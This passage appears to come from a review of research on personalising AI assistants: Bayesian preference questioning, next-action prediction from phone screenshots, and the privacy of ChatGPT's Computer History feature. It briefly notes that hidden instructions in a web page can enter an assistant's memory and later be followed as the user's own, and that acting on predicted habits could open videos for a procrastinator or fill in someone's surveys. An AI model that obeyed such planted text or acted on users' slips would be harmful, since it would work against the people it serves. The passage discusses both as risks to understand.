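A designer can take the centre of the starting model from a language model but should set the strength by testing how well the assistant learns. Arcanjo and colleagues chose a strength of 1 using data from 100 Swiss travellers and kept it for the other six collections, which was possible only because they had put all the weights on a common scale. It worked well enough there, so the strength may carry over between tasks more easily than the preferences do.

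### Choosing what to ask a new user

An assistant can also learn by asking, and data from other people can show which questions are worth asking. Someone who asks how to treat back pain may be a physiotherapist who wants the evidence or a patient who wants plain instructions, and neither is likely to say so. Language models handle this badly on their own. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29% of language models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less than a generic answer would have.

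Their own method, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences go together. In one version it sorts users into types. Suppose there are two equally common types, casual and formal. Of the casual users, 90% want a conversational tone and 10% want formal definitions, and for the formal users the figures are reversed. A new user says no to a conversational tone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is the formal type rises to 0.9, and the probability that they want formal definitions becomes

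$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The assistant has learned something about definitions without asking about them.

CAPE can choose its next question by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's type. Before the user answers anything, the question about tone has an information gain of 0.53 bits. If half the users of each type like humour, the answer to a question about humour is as hard to predict as the answer about tone, but it doesn't help predict the user's other preferences.

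Bose and colleagues tested the method on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. Each user cared about only two to four of the possible criteria for a good answer. After five questions, a language model wrote an answer based on the predicted preferences. The scores run from 0 for an answer that ignores the user's preferences to 100 for one based on complete knowledge of them.

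| Method | Questions | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 25 |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 | 80.8 |

CAPE did better than reinforcement learning on every kind of problem, even though it used a statistical model of about 12,000 numbers and reinforcement learning used a network of 8 billion. The network was trained on only one score at the end of each conversation, which gave little information about which questions had helped. On the maths problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions in the same order. CAPE chose different follow-up questions 39–62% of the time when two users gave different answers.

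However, the population average, which requires no questions, did better than reinforcement learning. Most of CAPE's score comes from knowing what people generally want, and its five questions added only about five points. This prior knowledge also affects the claim that CAPE needs between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer questions than reinforcement learning for the same result. On the social and common-sense problems, where the ratio was highest, the network trained by reinforcement learning was still behind the population average after five questions, so CAPE started ahead of it. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved each user about one question.

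For a new assistant, this is a good reason to collect profiles before working on clever questions. CAPE doesn't calculate whether the five extra points are worth five questions, which depends on how much the user minds answering. It asks a fixed number of questions, whereas the assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues weighs each question against the user's effort. The users were also simulated, with fixed and consistent preferences, while real people may contradict themselves or have no opinion until they see an answer.

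Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, train a model to detect when it lacks a relevant preference. Their program keeps a written profile of the user, searches it at each request, and asks the user when nothing in it applies. On conversations designed so that the profile would be insufficient, the model scored 68.4%, compared with 34.7% without the training. It was trained on other conversations from the same collection, so some of that gain may not carry over to other settings.

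### Predicting what a person will do next

An assistant can't predict which button someone will press just from knowing that they value an hour at 30 francs or like formal definitions. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) try to predict the actions themselves in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They used four weeks of screenshots from the phones of 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use. A model that can interpret images turned these into 360,000 short descriptions, such as "opens Slack and navigates to #research", so nobody had to label anything by hand.

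The predictor, LongNAP, uses a user's last 16 actions to predict the next eight. It first writes a short note about what the user seems to be doing and uses that note to search its earlier notes about the same person. It then revises its guess using the notes it finds and writes out the predicted actions. In training, another language model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the prediction matches what the person did next, and a closer match earns a higher reward.

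Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version of LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. It scored 0.38 on average. Ordinary behaviour cloning with the same network scored 0.21, and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a larger model given examples from the user's past but not trained on them, scored 0.27. Two of the researchers also compared predictions without the automatic judge and preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time.

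A score of 0.5 means roughly that the prediction has the right activity but misses some details. LongNAP reached this in 17.1% of cases. The researchers measured its confidence by drawing 20 predictions for the same moment and checking how closely they agreed. In the tenth of cases with the closest agreement, 26% of predictions reached 0.5. That is impressive for predicting eight phone actions in a row, since so many sequences are possible, but about three in four of even the most confident predictions were poor.

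LongNAP predicts new users less accurately. Shaikh and colleagues trained one version on ten people and tested it on five others, where it averaged about 0.26. Personal versions trained on those five people scored about 0.38, though over a different period. For the new users, LongNAP was only 13% better than Gemini with examples. It could also build up notes about each of them during the test, so its score for someone's first hour would probably be lower. The personal versions were trained on two weeks of data, which is more than 60 hours of watching at these users' average of four and a half hours a day, so they can't help a new user from the start.

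### A correct prediction is not a welcome action

Shaikh and colleagues released SleepWalk, a demonstration that passes LongNAP's predictions to a program that carries them out on the computer. If a right action did as much good as a wrong one did harm, SleepWalk would do more harm than good at the accuracy they report. By the break-even rule, a right action has to do nearly five times as much good as a wrong one does harm when 17% of predictions are right, and nearly three times as much when 26% are.

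Better accuracy wouldn't solve the whole problem. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually procrastinates. A perfect model would predict that this person is about to watch videos, and an assistant that acted on the prediction would open them. One of the two most predictable people in the study used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. If a program filled in the surveys instead, they would no longer record what that person thinks.

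LongNAP predicts what a person will do without separating what they want from their habits and slips. Like a clone trained without goals, it can't by itself distinguish one goal from another. Its notes sometimes mention a goal, but nobody has checked whether the notes are accurate. A designer could use such a predictor for assistance by giving it each candidate goal in turn and comparing how well it predicts the user's actions with each one, but none of these studies tested that.

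One assistant could still combine these methods. A prior over preferences, from a survey or a language model, could supply the rewards, including how much this user dislikes dark rooms or long journeys. Planning would turn those rewards into a policy for each goal, and a next-action predictor could adjust that policy to account for the user's habits. The assistant would still have to decide whether its help is worth offering.

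### What continuous observation records

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Computer History, which lets ChatGPT remember what a person does on a Mac. *ChatGPT kann sich künftig merken, was ihr am Mac macht* (Ben, 2026) reports that it builds a timeline from the apps and websites the user has selected. The user can then ask, for example, which document they were working on before lunch. Computer History also detects recurring sequences of work and suggests ways to automate them. Stopping at suggestions is sensible, because the system records what the user does but not why. IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a version that continuously follows the user's screen, meetings and calls could appear within six months.

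Computer History is off until the user turns it on. InternetUA's *ChatGPT запам'ятає вашу роботу на Mac* (2026) reports that the feature collects clicks, typing and the information that apps provide for accessibility tools, but takes no screenshots and records no sound. Users can exclude particular apps and sites. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not offer the feature in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom, and that the feature stores its memory files unencrypted. Other programs running under the same account may therefore be able to read the files. Hidden instructions in a web page or document can also end up in the record, and the assistant may later follow them as if they came from the user.

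The privacy risk depends on how much an assistant needs to see. Fern and colleagues' folder assistant needs only the clicks in one dialog box. A month of screenshots also contains bank balances, medical questions and messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Even the email programs of 1994 had to describe a message to a colleague's program to get advice about it. A language model's prior needs the least personal data, since it works from a description of the task. For most of the choices Arcanjo and colleagues studied, adding personal details brought little or no benefit.

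Shaikh and colleagues kept their recordings on secure servers approved for personal data, and they acknowledge that individual users can't easily do the same. They suggest running the predictor on the user's own device, or removing private details before sending anything to a larger model. Another option is to keep the notes about a user on the device and never train the network on that person's data. Judging by the scores for new users, this would lower accuracy from about 0.38 to about 0.26.
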